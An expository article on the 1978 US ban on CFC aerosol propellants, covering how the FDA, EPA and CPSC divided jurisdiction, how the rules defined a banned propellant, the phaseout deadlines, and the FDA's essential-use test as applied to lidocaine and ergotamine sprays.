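# Essential-use exemptions and product definitions in the 1978 US ban on CFC aerosol sprays

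## CFC sprays, the ozone finding and three agencies, 1974–1977

In March 1978 two US agencies, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as the propellant in most spray cans. Their rules defined a CFC as a small carbon molecule in which chlorine and fluorine have replaced every hydrogen atom. Chemists had concluded that the released gases rise through the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which screens out most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The agencies exempted a short list of sprays they judged essential, such as asthma inhalers.

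A third agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), worked alongside the other two. It issued a rule on warning labels but banned nothing, although accounts of the ban sometimes credit all three agencies. The EPA based its ban on the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), while the FDA relied mainly on the much older Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

### How a spray can works

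A spray can holds a product, such as hair lacquer or insecticide, and a propellant, which is a liquefied or compressed gas that pushes a different liquid or solid material out of the container. A liquefied propellant is mostly liquid inside the can, with a little vapor at the top. Pressing the button opens a valve, and the vapor forces the liquid mixture up a tube and out through a narrow nozzle. At ordinary air pressure, the propellant boils off at once and breaks the product into droplets. Inside the can, more propellant evaporates to fill the space the liquid has left, so the pressure barely changes as the can empties.

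Workers at the General Motors Research Laboratory invented CFCs as refrigerants in the early 1930s, according to Hoffmann and Klauder in *Fluorocarbons*, the FDA's environmental impact statement of February 1978. Refrigerators then used ethylene, which is flammable; sulfur dioxide, which is toxic and corrosive; or ammonia, which is all three. After the Second World War, researchers at the Department of Agriculture found that a pressurized refrigerant could spray insecticide as a fine mist, making it much more effective. Low-pressure valves appeared in the 1950s, and a mixture of CFC-11 and CFC-12 became the standard propellant.

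Hoffmann and Klauder's physical data suggest why fillers mixed CFC-11 and CFC-12. At 70°F, the pressure of CFC-12 alone is about 70 pounds per square inch above that of the surrounding air. The pressure of CFC-11 alone is below that of the surrounding air, so it would push nothing out of the can. A blend falls in between.

CFCs were popular because they do not burn, they dissolve other ingredients well and they give a fine spray, according to the preamble to the EPA's 1978 rule, a copy of which is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library folder *Stratospheric Ozone I (4 of 8)*. *Aerosol Sprays*, an article from the research institute Resources for the Future, adds that CFCs have no smell, leave no stain, are among the least toxic chemicals and have a long shelf life.

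Each substitute for CFCs had a drawback. Hydrocarbons such as butane behave much like CFCs and cost less, but they catch fire easily. Carbon dioxide and other compressed gases lose pressure as the can empties, and hand pumps do not easily produce an even mist of tiny droplets. Hair spray could still be made without CFCs, though it would be a little less convenient or a little more flammable. In May 1977 the agencies estimated that products without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less than the CFC versions.

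### The ozone finding

CFCs were safe to spray in a bathroom because they are inert. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland reported that, because nothing in the lower air breaks CFCs down, they diffuse slowly up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine attacks ozone in a chain reaction, and by the estimate in Resources each unit of chlorine removes about 10,000 ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, and skin cancer becomes more common. On 13 September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government on science, released two reports that supported the theory. Its best estimate was that releases at the 1973 rate would eventually remove about 7 percent of stratospheric ozone, with a range of 2 to 20 percent. The academy also warned that CFCs could warm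 the climate by trapping heat. Nobody had yet observed the ozone loss, because past releases had destroyed an estimated 0.5 percent, far too little to detect against natural swings of 5 percent in either direction.

### Which agency regulated which can

No single agency had authority over all aerosol sprays. The CPSC, which oversees the safety of household goods, had to define the limits of its authority in 1975, when a group called the PAM Club asked it to ban the cooking spray Pam. The group linked the spray to the deaths of teenagers who had inhaled it on purpose. The CPSC denied the petition because a cooking lubricant is a food, and the FDA regulates food. It then decided, by a vote of 3 to 2, that it could not regulate the propellant in any food, drug, cosmetic or pesticide spray. The FDA had authority over food, drug and cosmetic sprays, the EPA over pesticide sprays, and the CPSC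 over the propellants in all other consumer sprays.

That division gave the FDA about 85 percent of all products with CFC propellants, according to the CPSC in the three agencies' joint announcement of May 1977. The FDA was responsible for deodorants, antiperspirants, hair sprays and colognes, the EPA for pesticides and industrial sprays, and the CPSC for household cleaners and air fresheners.

Emission figures broadly agree with this split. In Hoffmann and Klauder's breakdown for 1973, hair products, antiperspirants and deodorants gave off 75 percent of the propellant gas by weight, and other personal products 8 percent. Household products gave off 6 percent, and pesticides, coatings, food sprays and a few other products the remaining 10 percent or so. A ban limited to the CPSC's cleaners and air fresheners would have left nearly all of these emissions untouched.

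### Why the CPSC left the ban to the EPA

Even so, the CPSC was the first agency asked for a ban. In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, petitioned it to outlaw spray cans with CFC propellants. ELR's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) reported that the petition drew on a study by Michael McElroy of Harvard, who predicted a 10 percent loss of ozone within 15 years if use continued at the same rate.

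The CPSC denied the petition in July 1975, again by 3 votes to 2. The month before, a federal task force on the stratosphere had called CFC releases a legitimate cause for concern but advised regulators to wait until the National Academy of Sciences finished its study. In its formal notice that August, the Commission said it did not have enough information to tell whether the ozone hypothesis was correct. The NRDC also asked the FDA to act in July 1975 and got much the same answer.

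After the Academy's reports and two more petitions from the NRDC and others, the CPSC reversed itself on 22 November 1976 and told its staff to draft a ban. It found that CFC propellants appeared to present an unreasonable risk of injury to consumers and that no feasible safety standard could protect the public adequately.

Congress had just passed TSCA, and the EPA planned to use it to propose its own restrictions by April 1977. In the same decision, the Commission said it might end its own proceeding if the EPA went ahead within a reasonable time. By May 1977 the Commission had agreed to let the EPA propose the phaseout, reasoning that TSCA gave the EPA broad authority over aerosols and made a CPSC ban unnecessary.

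The arrangement was practical because the CPSC could regulate only consumer products, whereas TSCA let the EPA stop the manufacture of CFCs for spray cans, including industrial ones. TSCA did not cover foods, drugs and cosmetics, however, so the FDA still had to write its own ban for those products, which made up most of the market.

In August 1977 the CPSC issued a label rule, *Self Pressurized Consumer Products Containing Chlorofluorocarbons*. It relied on a section of the Consumer Product Safety Act that lets the Commission make manufacturers give buyers "performance and technical data", so the ozone warning was legally a form of product information. From 20 February 1978 every CFC-propelled consumer spray entering interstate commerce had to carry the warning, and manufacturers and importers had to tell the Commission which of their products contained CFCs. The stated purpose was to let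 consumers make a conscious choice. The rule also applied to cans that expel only the CFC itself, which the FDA's ban of March 1978 did not cover.

The rule stayed in the federal code for almost half a century after the spray cans it covered had largely disappeared. In July 2026 the CPSC published an amendment to it, apparently as part of a notice listed in the agency's *Federal Register Notices* as "Removal of Obsolete or Unnecessary Requirements".

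Later descriptions misstated the CPSC's part. In October 1978, EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) credited all three agencies with having "ordered the phaseout". The mistake is easy to repeat because the three agencies planned and announced the work together.

### Acting before the science was settled

The Academy's committee judged that some regulation of CFCs was almost certain to become necessary, but it recommended waiting a year or two for better measurements because the delay would do very little harm. It calculated that halving US CFC use in 1979 instead of 1977 would change ozone depletion at any later date by at most one-sixth of 1 percent. Resources equates this with perhaps fewer than five extra deaths a year, more than a century later.

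The agencies acted within a month anyway. On 12 October 1976 Russell Train, the EPA's administrator, announced that the United States would begin phasing out nonessential uses of CFCs. The FDA told the White House's Council on Environmental Quality the same day that it would do likewise for products under its law. The agencies accepted that the estimates were uncertain and that more research would help, but they saw no good reason to delay, because the possible harm was long-term and worldwide and the sprays in question were mostly conveniences.

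Train put the scientific case more firmly than the Academy had. In *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*, which opened the meeting on 3 December, Train (1976) said the Academy's report confirmed the predictions about ozone. His opening summary of its findings did not mention the advice to wait.

When the FDA took comments on the ban, the American Chemical Society objected to this approach. It called the proposal a dangerous precedent and the first regulation to rest on an "unverified scientific projection." The FDA answered in the 1978 preamble, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library folder, that scientists in government, universities and industry had examined the models closely and tested several parts of them. It added that the law did not require it to wait until people had been harmed.

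The FDA's schedule was a better answer to the Academy's call for delay. The phaseout's first date was October 1978, just over two years after the Academy reported. The agencies had in effect used the recommended delay to write the rules and give manufacturers notice, and they could still withdraw the ban if new research undercut it. They disagreed with the Academy mostly about whether to commit in advance, and very little about when the use of CFCs in sprays should stop.

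### Warning labels, then a proposed ban

The idea of exempting essential uses appeared almost from the start. On 18 October 1976 the EPA urged pesticide makers to switch propellants voluntarily. It also gave notice that it would presume against CFCs in any product submitted for registration unless the maker showed that they were essential to the product's safety and effectiveness.

On 26 November the FDA announced that it intended to phase out nonessential uses of CFCs in the products it regulated, and it asked industry to identify essential uses that had no substitute. The same day it proposed warning labels for the period before a ban could take effect. The label rule became final on 29 April 1977 and applied to products shipped after October of that year. It covered human and animal foods, cosmetics, animal drugs and, with a few exceptions, nonprescription drugs and medical devices. Human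 prescription drugs did not need the label. The required text warned that the can contained a CFC that might harm public health and the environment by reducing ozone in the upper atmosphere. The CPSC adopted the same wording that August. The EPA ordered pesticide makers to name the gas on the label.

The labels were a stopgap. The agencies wanted shoppers to start avoiding CFC sprays while the compulsory phaseout worked its way through the rulemaking process. On 13 May 1977 the FDA and the EPA published the proposed bans, with a joint timetable in three steps:

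- From 15 October 1978, no company could make CFCs for use in aerosol products.
- From 15 December 1978, companies had to stop filling cans with CFC propellants.
- From 15 April 1979, no company could introduce products with CFC propellants into interstate commerce, though stock already on the market could stay there.

The ban applied first at the chemical plant and last at the point of shipment, which gave each stage of the industry time to use up what it had bought from the one before. The EPA estimated that the aerosol industry would lose between $169 million and $267 million a year for four years. Consumers might save between $58 million and $240 million a year by buying the cheaper alternatives.

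The proposal would have exempted products in which the CFC was necessary. The FDA's proposed text listed five classes of product, including nonprescription inhalers for bronchial asthma, contraceptive vaginal foams, and cytology fixatives, which are sprays that preserve cell samples for cancer tests. For products under the EPA, the CPSC announcement named a warning device for mine safety, release agents that keep plastic from sticking to certain molds, and some sprays against flying insects. The final lists of March 1978 differed and, for instance, left out the fixatives. The proposal also left nonpropellant uses, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, for separate rules that the agencies expected to propose the next year.

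### How big the market was

The agencies' published figures for the CFC spray market at first seem to disagree. In May 1977 they said that Americans bought 2.4 billion spray cans a year and that the ban would affect a third to a half of them, or 800 million to 1.2 billion cans. Ten months later the EPA wrote that CFCs had propelled 50 percent of aerosol products five years before and now propelled an estimated 20 percent. By weight, propellant releases fell from 511 million pounds (about 232,000 metric tons) in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, a drop of only two-fifths.

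The figures differ mostly because they are for different dates. The market was shrinking quickly, so a half in 1973, between a third and a half in the figures available by spring 1977, and a fifth by March 1978 can all be roughly right. The weights measure the gas rather than the cans, and the later weight is uncertain because Hoffmann and Klauder inferred the 1977 releases. They reduced the 1973 estimate by 40 percent, the fall in propellant sales that CFC manufacturers had reported over three years.

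Spread over 800 million to 1.2 billion cans, 300 million pounds of gas is 4 to 6 ounces a can. If only a fifth of 2.4 billion cans still used CFCs, each would have held 10 ounces, which is hard to believe because the 1973 average was about 7, assuming the same total number of cans. Either the EPA's 20 percent describes the market in early 1978, after more brands had switched, or the brands that kept CFCs used the most gas. Antiperspirants and hair sprays, which gave off three-quarters of the propellant in 1973, would fit the second explanation.

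The decline had several causes. Hoffmann and Klauder credit public worry about ozone and, in 1977, heavy industry advertising for other ways of delivering the same products. Some companies had acted much earlier. According to SC Johnson, a maker of household products, its chief executive, Sam Johnson, announced on 17 June 1975 that the company had taken CFC propellants off its production lines, while another industry executive was urging him to wait for a longer study. At least 29 states considered laws on CFC sprays, and Oregon and Minnesota banned their sale. The prospect of a federal ban must also have influenced some manufacturers after October 1976, so the decline was not purely voluntary.

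The May 1977 announcement promised to eliminate about 60 percent of American CFC emissions. That matches the estimate for 1973, when propellants accounted for 511 million of the 824 million pounds of all fluorocarbon emissions. On Hoffmann and Klauder's figures, however, annual propellant emissions had fallen by about 200 million pounds, or 40 percent, to 300 million before either ban took effect. If other uses held steady, the propellant share by 1977 was closer to half. Hoffmann and Klauder calculated the effects on ozone and skin cancer as if releases would continue at the 1973 rate, but they warned readers to keep the drop in mind. The smaller market also meant that the EPA's rule would cost industry much less than it would have a few years earlier.

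## How the March 1978 rules defined a banned spray

The FDA and the EPA published their final rules on 17 March 1978 in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal of regulations. In a short notice that followed, the CPSC confirmed that it would issue no ban of its own. Each rule describes a kind of gas and its function in the can, rather than listing banned sprays, and bans every spray that fits the description unless the agency has listed it as an essential use.

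A manufacturer could therefore keep using CFCs in two ways. It could ask for a place on the essential-use list, which meant proving a substantial benefit and the lack of an alternative, or it could argue that the CFC in its product was not a propellant. Several manufacturers tried that argument, which required no proof of benefit.

### Which gases the ban covered

Both agencies defined the banned gas by its structure, as any "fully halogenated chlorofluoroalkane". An alkane is a molecule of carbon and hydrogen with only single bonds between its carbon atoms, and the halogens are the family of elements that includes chlorine and fluorine. The EPA explained in its 1978 preamble that a gas meets the definition if its molecules contain only chlorine, fluorine and carbon and have no double or triple bonds between carbon atoms. A molecule of CFC-12, for example, is a carbon atom bonded to two chlorine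 and two fluorine atoms, which leaves no bond for hydrogen.

The definition excludes any gas whose molecules contain hydrogen. HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon, differs from CFC-12 only in that a hydrogen atom replaces one of the chlorines, and neither ban applied to it. The chemistry supports this distinction, since gases that keep some hydrogen add much less chlorine to the stratosphere than fully halogenated ones, according to the EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993). By then, however, the agency considered the hydrogen-containing gases a significant threat too.

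Trade associations told the FDA that HCFC-22 and a similar gas, HCFC-142b, were technically the most feasible replacements for CFC propellants. Both gases had caused mutations in bacteria in the Ames test. The main producers, DuPont and Allied Chemical, advised against using either gas in consumer sprays until further tests showed it was safe. Both substitutes were legal but not yet usable, and industry cited the wait for those tests as one reason for a later deadline.

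### What made a gas a propellant

The FDA defined a propellant as a liquefied or compressed gas used "in whole or in part" to expel a liquid or solid material "different from the propellant". The material could be in the same self-pressurized container as the gas or in a separate one. The definition excluded CFCs used to aerate foamed or sprayed food.

Makers of sprays for sore muscles put this wording to its hardest test. The sprays chill the skin as the CFC evaporates, so the makers argued that the CFC was the active ingredient and that the ban should not apply. They added that no other propellant could produce the cooling effect and that the sprays released little gas. The FDA considered five such products and separated them by what was in the can:

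- Three were pure CFC. The gas expelled only itself, so there was no different material and, in law, no propellant. The ban did not apply.
- One was 83 percent CFC and 17 percent ethyl chloride, another liquid that cools the skin. Ethyl chloride is a different material, but it did not depend on the CFC to get out of the can. The ban did not apply here either.
- One contained two CFCs along with menthol, camphor, methyl salicylate and isopropyl alcohol. The CFCs cooled the skin, but they also pushed out the other ingredients. The ban applied.

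This outcome is odd for a rule meant to protect ozone. A can of pure CFC releases more of the gas than a same-sized can that also contains menthol and alcohol, yet only the mixture became illegal. The FDA said it would deal with the pure sprays when it considered nonpropellant uses. In 1993 the EPA was still writing rules for pressurized cans that had escaped the 1978 ban because of its "narrow definition" of a propellant.

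The words "in whole or in part" brought the menthol spray under the ban. The FDA pointed out that many propellants have a second function, which is unsurprising for gases that are also good solvents. If a second function were enough to exempt a spray, many products would qualify and the makers of many others would claim that theirs did. The FDA regulated most CFC sprays, so a narrow or uncertain definition in its rule could have seriously weakened the whole ban. Because the FDA's argument was about keeping the ban enforceable, it did not need or try to show that the menthol spray was worse for the ozone layer than the pure one.

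The FDA applied the same reasoning to a hand lotion that protected dentists' skin from irritation. Its CFCs were both the propellant and the solvent for the active ingredients, and the commenter called them the only satisfactory nontoxic solvent. The FDA refused an exemption, noting that protective hand lotions were also available as creams.

The phrase about a separate container was added after May 1977, when the FDA proposed to define a propellant as a gas that expels material from "a self-pressurized container". One commenter then asked for an essential-use exemption for a self-powered atomizer, which sprays anesthetic into the throat and windpipe before a doctor inserts a breathing tube. The CFC was in a separate cylinder and drove out the contents of a second container when the user connected the two.

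The FDA denied the exemption request because the commenter had sent only a picture and a description. The agency also realized from the request that its proposed wording might not cover the device, because the anesthetic came out of a container that had no pressure of its own. The FDA said it had never meant to leave out such products and feared that a gap would encourage companies to develop new ones. It rewrote the definition to cover a propellant in either container and specified that a separate gas cylinder is itself a self-pressurized container under the ban.

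The FDA was more lenient with food. An aerating agent is a gas that turns a topping or spread into foam as it leaves the can, and it inevitably helps push the food out. That would normally make it a propellant under the phrase "in whole or in part", but the FDA excluded it. The agency also amended its food-additive rule for chloropentafluoroethane, a CFC used as an aerating agent, so that any propellant effect had to be incidental and no greater than aeration required. Toppings and spreads were also exempt from the FDA's ozone warning label. The FDA's *Warning Statements for Products Containing or Manufactured With Chlorofluorocarbons* (1996) ended that exemption, after Congress had required warnings on everything that contains a CFC.

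The EPA's definition was similar but narrower. It covered a liquefied or compressed gas in a container whose purpose is to expel different material "from the container". It omitted the words "in whole or in part" and the reference to a separate container. Read literally, the EPA's rule seems not to cover a paint sprayer driven by a separate CFC cylinder, although the FDA had covered that arrangement for medical devices on the same day.

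The EPA gave two examples of nonpropellant uses. If CFC-12 expels CFC-113 from a can, only the CFC-12 is a propellant, so a manufacturer could presumably have replaced it with carbon dioxide and kept selling CFC-113 in a spray can. If a can holds only CFC-12, as a chilling spray does, the ban does not apply. The EPA left both uses to a later investigation. The FDA assured six commenters that its rule would not stop them from using CFCs to make polystyrene foam sheets.

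### How each law made a spray illegal

The FDA's ban declared any food, drug, device or cosmetic in a self-pressurized container with a CFC propellant "adulterated and/or misbranded" unless its use was on the essential list. The food and drug law already prohibited companies from shipping adulterated or misbranded products in interstate commerce, so the declaration was enough to make the sprays illegal. As its authority, the FDA cited several sections of that law and the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to prepare environmental impact statements.

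The FDA also classed any such drug spray as a "new drug", however long it had been on the market. A company may not sell a new drug until the FDA has approved an application showing that it is safe and effective. The menthol muscle spray had never gone through that review, so its maker had to file an application by 15 June 1978 and, if the FDA approved it, petition for a place on the essential list. The prospects were poor, as the FDA noted that, according to one submission, the product could be sold as a liquid concentrate, and that only anecdotes supported the claim that the spray worked better.

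Some nonprescription asthma inhalers and contraceptive foams were on the essential list but had no approved application, and their makers also had until 15 June to submit one. The FDA accepted a shortened application but asked for full manufacturing details because the delivery system was unusual. Companies with an approved drug that was not on the list had until 1 October 1978 to submit a new formula or to give up their approval and their right to a hearing. If they did neither, the FDA would begin withdrawing the approval.

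Foods and cosmetics had no such process, and the ban on them proved absolute. By 1996 the FDA had identified no essential use of CFC propellants in food, cosmetics or animal food. The ban on cosmetics was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026, as one sentence that refers readers to the main rule. In the online edition of the code, the eCFR's *Chlorofluorocarbon propellants* (1978) lists the original notice of 17 March 1978 as its only source.

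The EPA's rule prohibited companies from making or importing CFCs for use as propellants, selling them to be put into spray cans, or filling the cans with them. TSCA allows the agency to restrict a chemical that presents an unreasonable risk to health or the environment, and the EPA found that CFC releases from nonessential sprays presented such a risk.

The import ban covered the gas in any form, including gas already inside a finished can. The EPA explained that otherwise foreign factories could have mass-produced the banned sprays and shipped them to the United States, making the rule meaningless.

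### Who regulated the gas in a hair spray

The EPA had originally planned a broader ban. Its May 1977 proposal would have prohibited companies from making CFCs for any propellant use that the EPA or the FDA had not found essential. Several commenters objected that TSCA's exclusion of foods, drugs and cosmetics also covered the propellants used in them.

The EPA largely conceded the point. The food and drug law counts an ingredient of a drug as a drug, and it treats the ingredients of food, cosmetics and devices in much the same way. Gas that a company makes to propel hair spray is therefore under FDA jurisdiction from the start. But CFC-12 for hair spray and CFC-12 for oven cleaner are the same substance, made in the same way, so which agency is responsible depends on how the manufacturer intends the gas to be used.

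The EPA put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. It would presume that TSCA applied to any batch of CFCs unless the company could clearly show that it was making the gas for a food, drug, cosmetic or device. The agency justified the presumption by predicting that, after October 1978, nearly all CFCs would go to other uses, such as refrigeration. It also said that which law applied would matter little, because the two bans had the same purpose and any propellant outside one agency's authority would fall under the other's.

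The EPA reached the opposite conclusion for insecticides, even though TSCA excludes pesticides too. The pesticide law does not count a raw material or inert ingredient as a pesticide unless it kills pests itself, so TSCA covers a CFC until a company mixes it with the active ingredient. The EPA therefore concluded that it could ban the filling of insecticide cans under TSCA. It pointed to a remark in the Senate debate on the bill that a chemical could be subject first to TSCA and later to the pesticide law. The proposal had already prohibited companies from making CFCs for most insecticides, so the change had little practical effect beyond simplifying enforcement, which would focus on the companies that filled the cans.

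Because the ban depended on the intended use of the CFCs, the EPA needed a record of it. A company that made CFCs for any propellant use had to get a signed statement from every customer saying whether the gas was for a permitted propellant use or for something else. Propellant manufacturers also had to report which customers had bought it and how much, and their chief executives had to sign the reports. Companies that filled cans under the EPA's rule had to report what they had bought and how much had gone into each exempt use. The reports were due in March of 1980, 1981 and 1982. The EPA wanted them partly to choose which plants to inspect and partly to remind senior managers of the ban.

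### Exports and state laws

CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere, so the EPA found that sprays made in the United States and used abroad also posed an unreasonable risk to Americans. When one commenter disputed this, the EPA replied that higher emissions increase the risk wherever they occur, and that it wanted to emphasize the country's concern about releases worldwide.

The final rule on exports was more modest than that finding. It banned companies from filling cans with CFC propellant for export, with the same exemptions as for the home market. It did not stop them from exporting the bulk gas, which foreign companies could put into spray cans. The EPA thought that very little bulk gas was exported for this purpose compared with exports for refrigeration, and said it would reconsider if the amount rose.

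The rules left the status of exported food, drugs and cosmetics uncertain. In 1977 the FDA had suggested that TSCA would cover them wherever the food and drug law exempted exports. After commenters objected, the FDA declined to take a final position, and the EPA exempted these products from its rule on exports. As the two rules were worded, an American plant could apparently keep filling cans with CFC hair spray for foreign buyers. This seems to be an exception to the EPA's assurance that the bans left no gap between them. The FDA also told one commenter that it had no power to stop the overseas subsidiaries of American companies from making or selling CFCs.

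The EPA's rule also limited the states, some of which already had their own bans. Under TSCA, once the EPA has restricted a chemical, a state may keep or adopt its own rule on the same risk only if the rule is identical to the EPA's, carries out another federal law, or prohibits the use of the chemical altogether. A state could therefore be stricter than the EPA by banning a use outright.

### Three deadlines and the old stock

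The final rules kept the three dates proposed in May 1977, but not every date applied to every spray:

| Date | Food, drug and cosmetic sprays (FDA rule) | Other sprays (EPA rule) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 1978 | No restriction yet | No making CFCs for use as propellants |
| 15 December 1978 | No making or packaging the product | No filling cans, no selling bulk gas for filling, no imports for propellant use |
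| 15 April 1979 | No first shipment in interstate commerce | No further restriction |

The EPA had also proposed restricting shipments of finished cans, but dropped this because it thought controlling the gas and the filling of cans would be enough. In its October 1978 press release, the EPA said that the phaseout included a ban on interstate shipment of existing stocks from 15 April 1979, without distinguishing between the two groups of sprays. A report in the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*, *Chlorofluorocarbon phaseout begins*, gave the same date for all CFC sprays.

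The October deadline also did not cover gas intended for food, drugs and cosmetics, because the EPA's rule did not apply to that gas and the FDA's rule set no deadline for making it. The rules would have allowed a chemical company to keep making propellant for deodorants until December if it could prove the gas was for that use. But it had little reason to, because from 15 December no one could legally put the gas into those cans.

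The FDA's April 1979 deadline applied only when a finished product first entered interstate commerce, so wholesalers and retailers could still sell cans shipped before then. Recalling those cans would have achieved little, since the gas in an unsold can eventually escapes or has to be disposed of.

### Why the agencies rejected a tax, labels and delay

One commenter asked whether the FDA had considered a federal tax on CFC sprays. The FDA doubted that a tax would reduce sales enough, and pointed out that only Congress could impose one. It also objected in principle, because a tax would let people willing to pay more decide "the extent of risk that all must bear".

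Congress taxed CFCs from January 1990 and raised the rate every year. In 1993 the EPA credited the tax with encouraging companies to recycle and switch to other chemicals, and reported that production of the most damaging ozone-depleting substances was more than 40 percent below the limits of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on such chemicals. This suggests the FDA underestimated what a tax could do. But it is weak evidence for using a tax instead of a ban, because production limits were already in force and companies knew a complete phaseout was coming.

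TSCA required the EPA to choose the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection, so it had to explain why warning labels were inadequate. It said that labels would not reduce emissions enough. Like the FDA, it also argued that if some shoppers ignored the labels and kept buying CFC sprays, everyone else would be exposed to the effects without having chosen to be.

The FDA gave a similar answer to a commenter who warned that consumers might lose their right to "free choice" in the spray can market. It agreed that choice was desirable and that some people would lose a product they liked, but it argued that buying a CFC spray took free choice away from people who did not want to run the risk.

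Most of the objections were requests for more time. Some commenters wanted a delay of two or three years for research. A major CFC manufacturer asked the FDA to keep the same deadlines but wait until June 1978 to issue the rule, so that the National Academy of Sciences could reassess the data. Others asked for the ban to start in December 1980. They argued that a short delay would do little harm, that propellant sales had already fallen by 40 percent, and that the safety of the two HCFCs might not be settled until late 1979.

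The FDA answered the point about falling sales by citing a recent NASA estimate that continued releases at the 1975 rate would eventually destroy between 10.8 and 16.5 percent of stratospheric ozone. That was about twice the Academy's best estimate of 7 percent, and the FDA said the increase more than canceled out the benefit of lower American sales. A rough calculation supports that claim. Even if releases had fallen by 40 percent worldwide, and ozone loss had fallen in proportion, the middle of NASA's range would still give a loss of about 8 percent. In fact, the decline in American sales had not noticeably reduced world production.

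The FDA replied that the safety of the HCFCs was irrelevant because pumps, sticks and other substitutes without propellant were already on sale. It had no comparable answer to the claim, based on the Academy's own calculation, that a delay would do little harm. It pointed out instead that nobody could say when the remaining scientific questions would be settled, so a delay to wait for answers might continue indefinitely.

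Some practical objections, such as a possible shortage of spray pumps, were harder to dismiss. Manufacturers were making about 300 million pumps a year and might be able to double output each year, but the agencies had expected the ban to affect at least 800 million cans. The FDA agreed that pumps might run short for a while and suggested refillable containers, so that one pump could serve two or three bottles of hair spray.

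The FDA also expected the phaseout to cost about 1,700 jobs, although growth in other kinds of packaging would replace some of them. The companies that filled the cans would suffer most. Many were small and would struggle to raise the money to convert their production lines to flammable hydrocarbons. The FDA accepted that some might go out of business, but said it was unclear whether a longer phaseout would save them.

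## The FDA's essential-use test and its first decisions

A company whose spray met the FDA's definition of a banned product could keep its CFC propellant only if the agency listed the use as essential. The first list, in the rule of March 1978, had five entries, all of them drugs for people:

- steroid sprays for the nose, which reduce inflammation
- steroid inhalers, which reduce inflammation in the lungs
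- inhaled adrenergic bronchodilators, which open the airways during an asthma attack
- contraceptive vaginal foams
- ergotamine tartrate inhalers, which treat migraine

All except the foams had to be metered-dose products, which deliver a fixed amount of the drug with each press. The first three entries describe whole classes of drug, while the ergotamine entry names a single drug. A company with a new steroid inhaler therefore needed the FDA's usual approval but did not have to argue again that the CFC was essential.

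The FDA kept four of the five classes it had proposed in May 1977, dropped the fifth, cytology fixatives, and added ergotamine. It explained both changes in the preamble to the final rule, where it also answered more than a dozen other exemption requests. The preamble is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library folder.

### The three conditions

Anyone could petition the FDA to add a use to the list. The petitioner had to make "an adequate showing" of three things, which the agency set out in section 2.125(f) of its regulations:

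1. No technically feasible alternative to the CFC exists for that product.
2. The product provides a substantial health, environmental or other public benefit that people could not obtain without the CFC.
3. The use does not release a significant amount of CFCs into the atmosphere, or the consequences of refusing it would warrant the release.

To be exempt, a spray had to meet all three conditions. The third allowed a large release of CFCs if refusing the exemption would do enough harm.

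The burden of proof was on the petitioner. If a company left an obvious substitute out of its petition, the FDA could refuse the request without showing that the substitute worked equally well. This was reasonable because a manufacturer knows which propellants it has tried and why they failed, and the agency usually does not.

People with no product to sell could petition the FDA, and one of the requests it considered in 1978 came from a dermatologist. When a commenter complained that five classes of product were too few, the FDA replied that it had provided for petitions because the list might be incomplete, and it encouraged people to submit them with supporting data. The 1978 rule had no matching test for removing a use from the list, although anyone could ask the FDA to change a regulation through its general procedure.

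One commenter proposed a much looser standard that would exempt every nonprescription medicine whose propellant served more than the consumer's convenience. The FDA refused because, under it, companies would not have to show that no feasible alternative offered the same benefit. Manufacturers of most medicated sprays could claim some advantage over a cream or a tablet, such as a more even coating, so this standard would have exempted a large part of the drug market.

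The Michigan Department of Public Health, by contrast, asked the FDA to ban drugs containing CFCs. The agency replied only that the petition supported the action it was taking, and kept its exemptions.

### Lidocaine, condition by condition

The FDA's refusal to exempt a lidocaine spray illustrates the test well because there was a respectable case for exempting it. The spray delivered a metered dose of lidocaine, a local anesthetic, to numb the gums and the lining of the mouth.

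Under the first condition, the commenter had to rule out alternatives. It explained why other propellants were unsatisfactory, partly because some might be toxic if the patient inhaled them. It also explained why an ointment would not work, and the FDA did not object. The agency added, in the product's favor, that a dentist using a spray can with no metering valve could not control the dose, and the drug could cause serious side effects elsewhere in the body.

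But the commenter did not discuss two other ways a dentist could give lidocaine, by injection or with a cotton swab. The FDA rejected the request because nobody had explained why these methods would not work as well as the spray, though it did not itself find that they would.

This gap also undermined the case on the second condition. The FDA accepted that metering was important if a dentist sprayed the drug, but the condition required a benefit that patients could not get without a CFC. If a swab could numb the gums safely, the metering valve was needed only because the drug was sprayed.

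On the third condition, the commenter said that the product went only to dentists and that treating each patient would release very little CFC. The FDA did not comment on this, and did not need to, because the request had already failed.

The FDA invited the commenter to try again with a petition explaining why the other delivery methods were unacceptable. A dentist might plausibly have said that patients want a numbing spray partly to avoid a needle, and that a swab gives no fixed dose. The refusal therefore settled very little about lidocaine sprays, and by 1997 the essential-use list included anesthetics that doctors apply to mucous membranes through a cannula, a thin tube.

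### Why ergotamine succeeded

Ergotamine was the only product the FDA added to its proposed list. The comment supporting the addition discussed in detail the lack of an alternative to the CFC, repeating material the FDA had received after its first call for information in November 1976.

The case for a health benefit rested on comparing the inhaler with each of the other ways of taking ergotamine. Data showed that inhaled ergotamine acted as fast as the same dose injected into a muscle. A tablet was a poor substitute because people with migraine often feel sick and have trouble swallowing a tablet and keeping it down.

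The remaining alternative was injection, which was just as fast and did not depend on the patient's stomach. The FDA answered that the inhaler gave migraine patients a unique benefit "not available in other forms of self-medication". It thus compared the inhaler only with treatments that patients could give themselves, presumably at home during an attack. This explains much of the difference from the lidocaine case, where a dentist was already present and could use a needle.

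The product also released little CFC. Its container weighed 7 grams and had a metering valve. The average CFC spray can of 1973 held roughly 28 times that weight in propellant alone.

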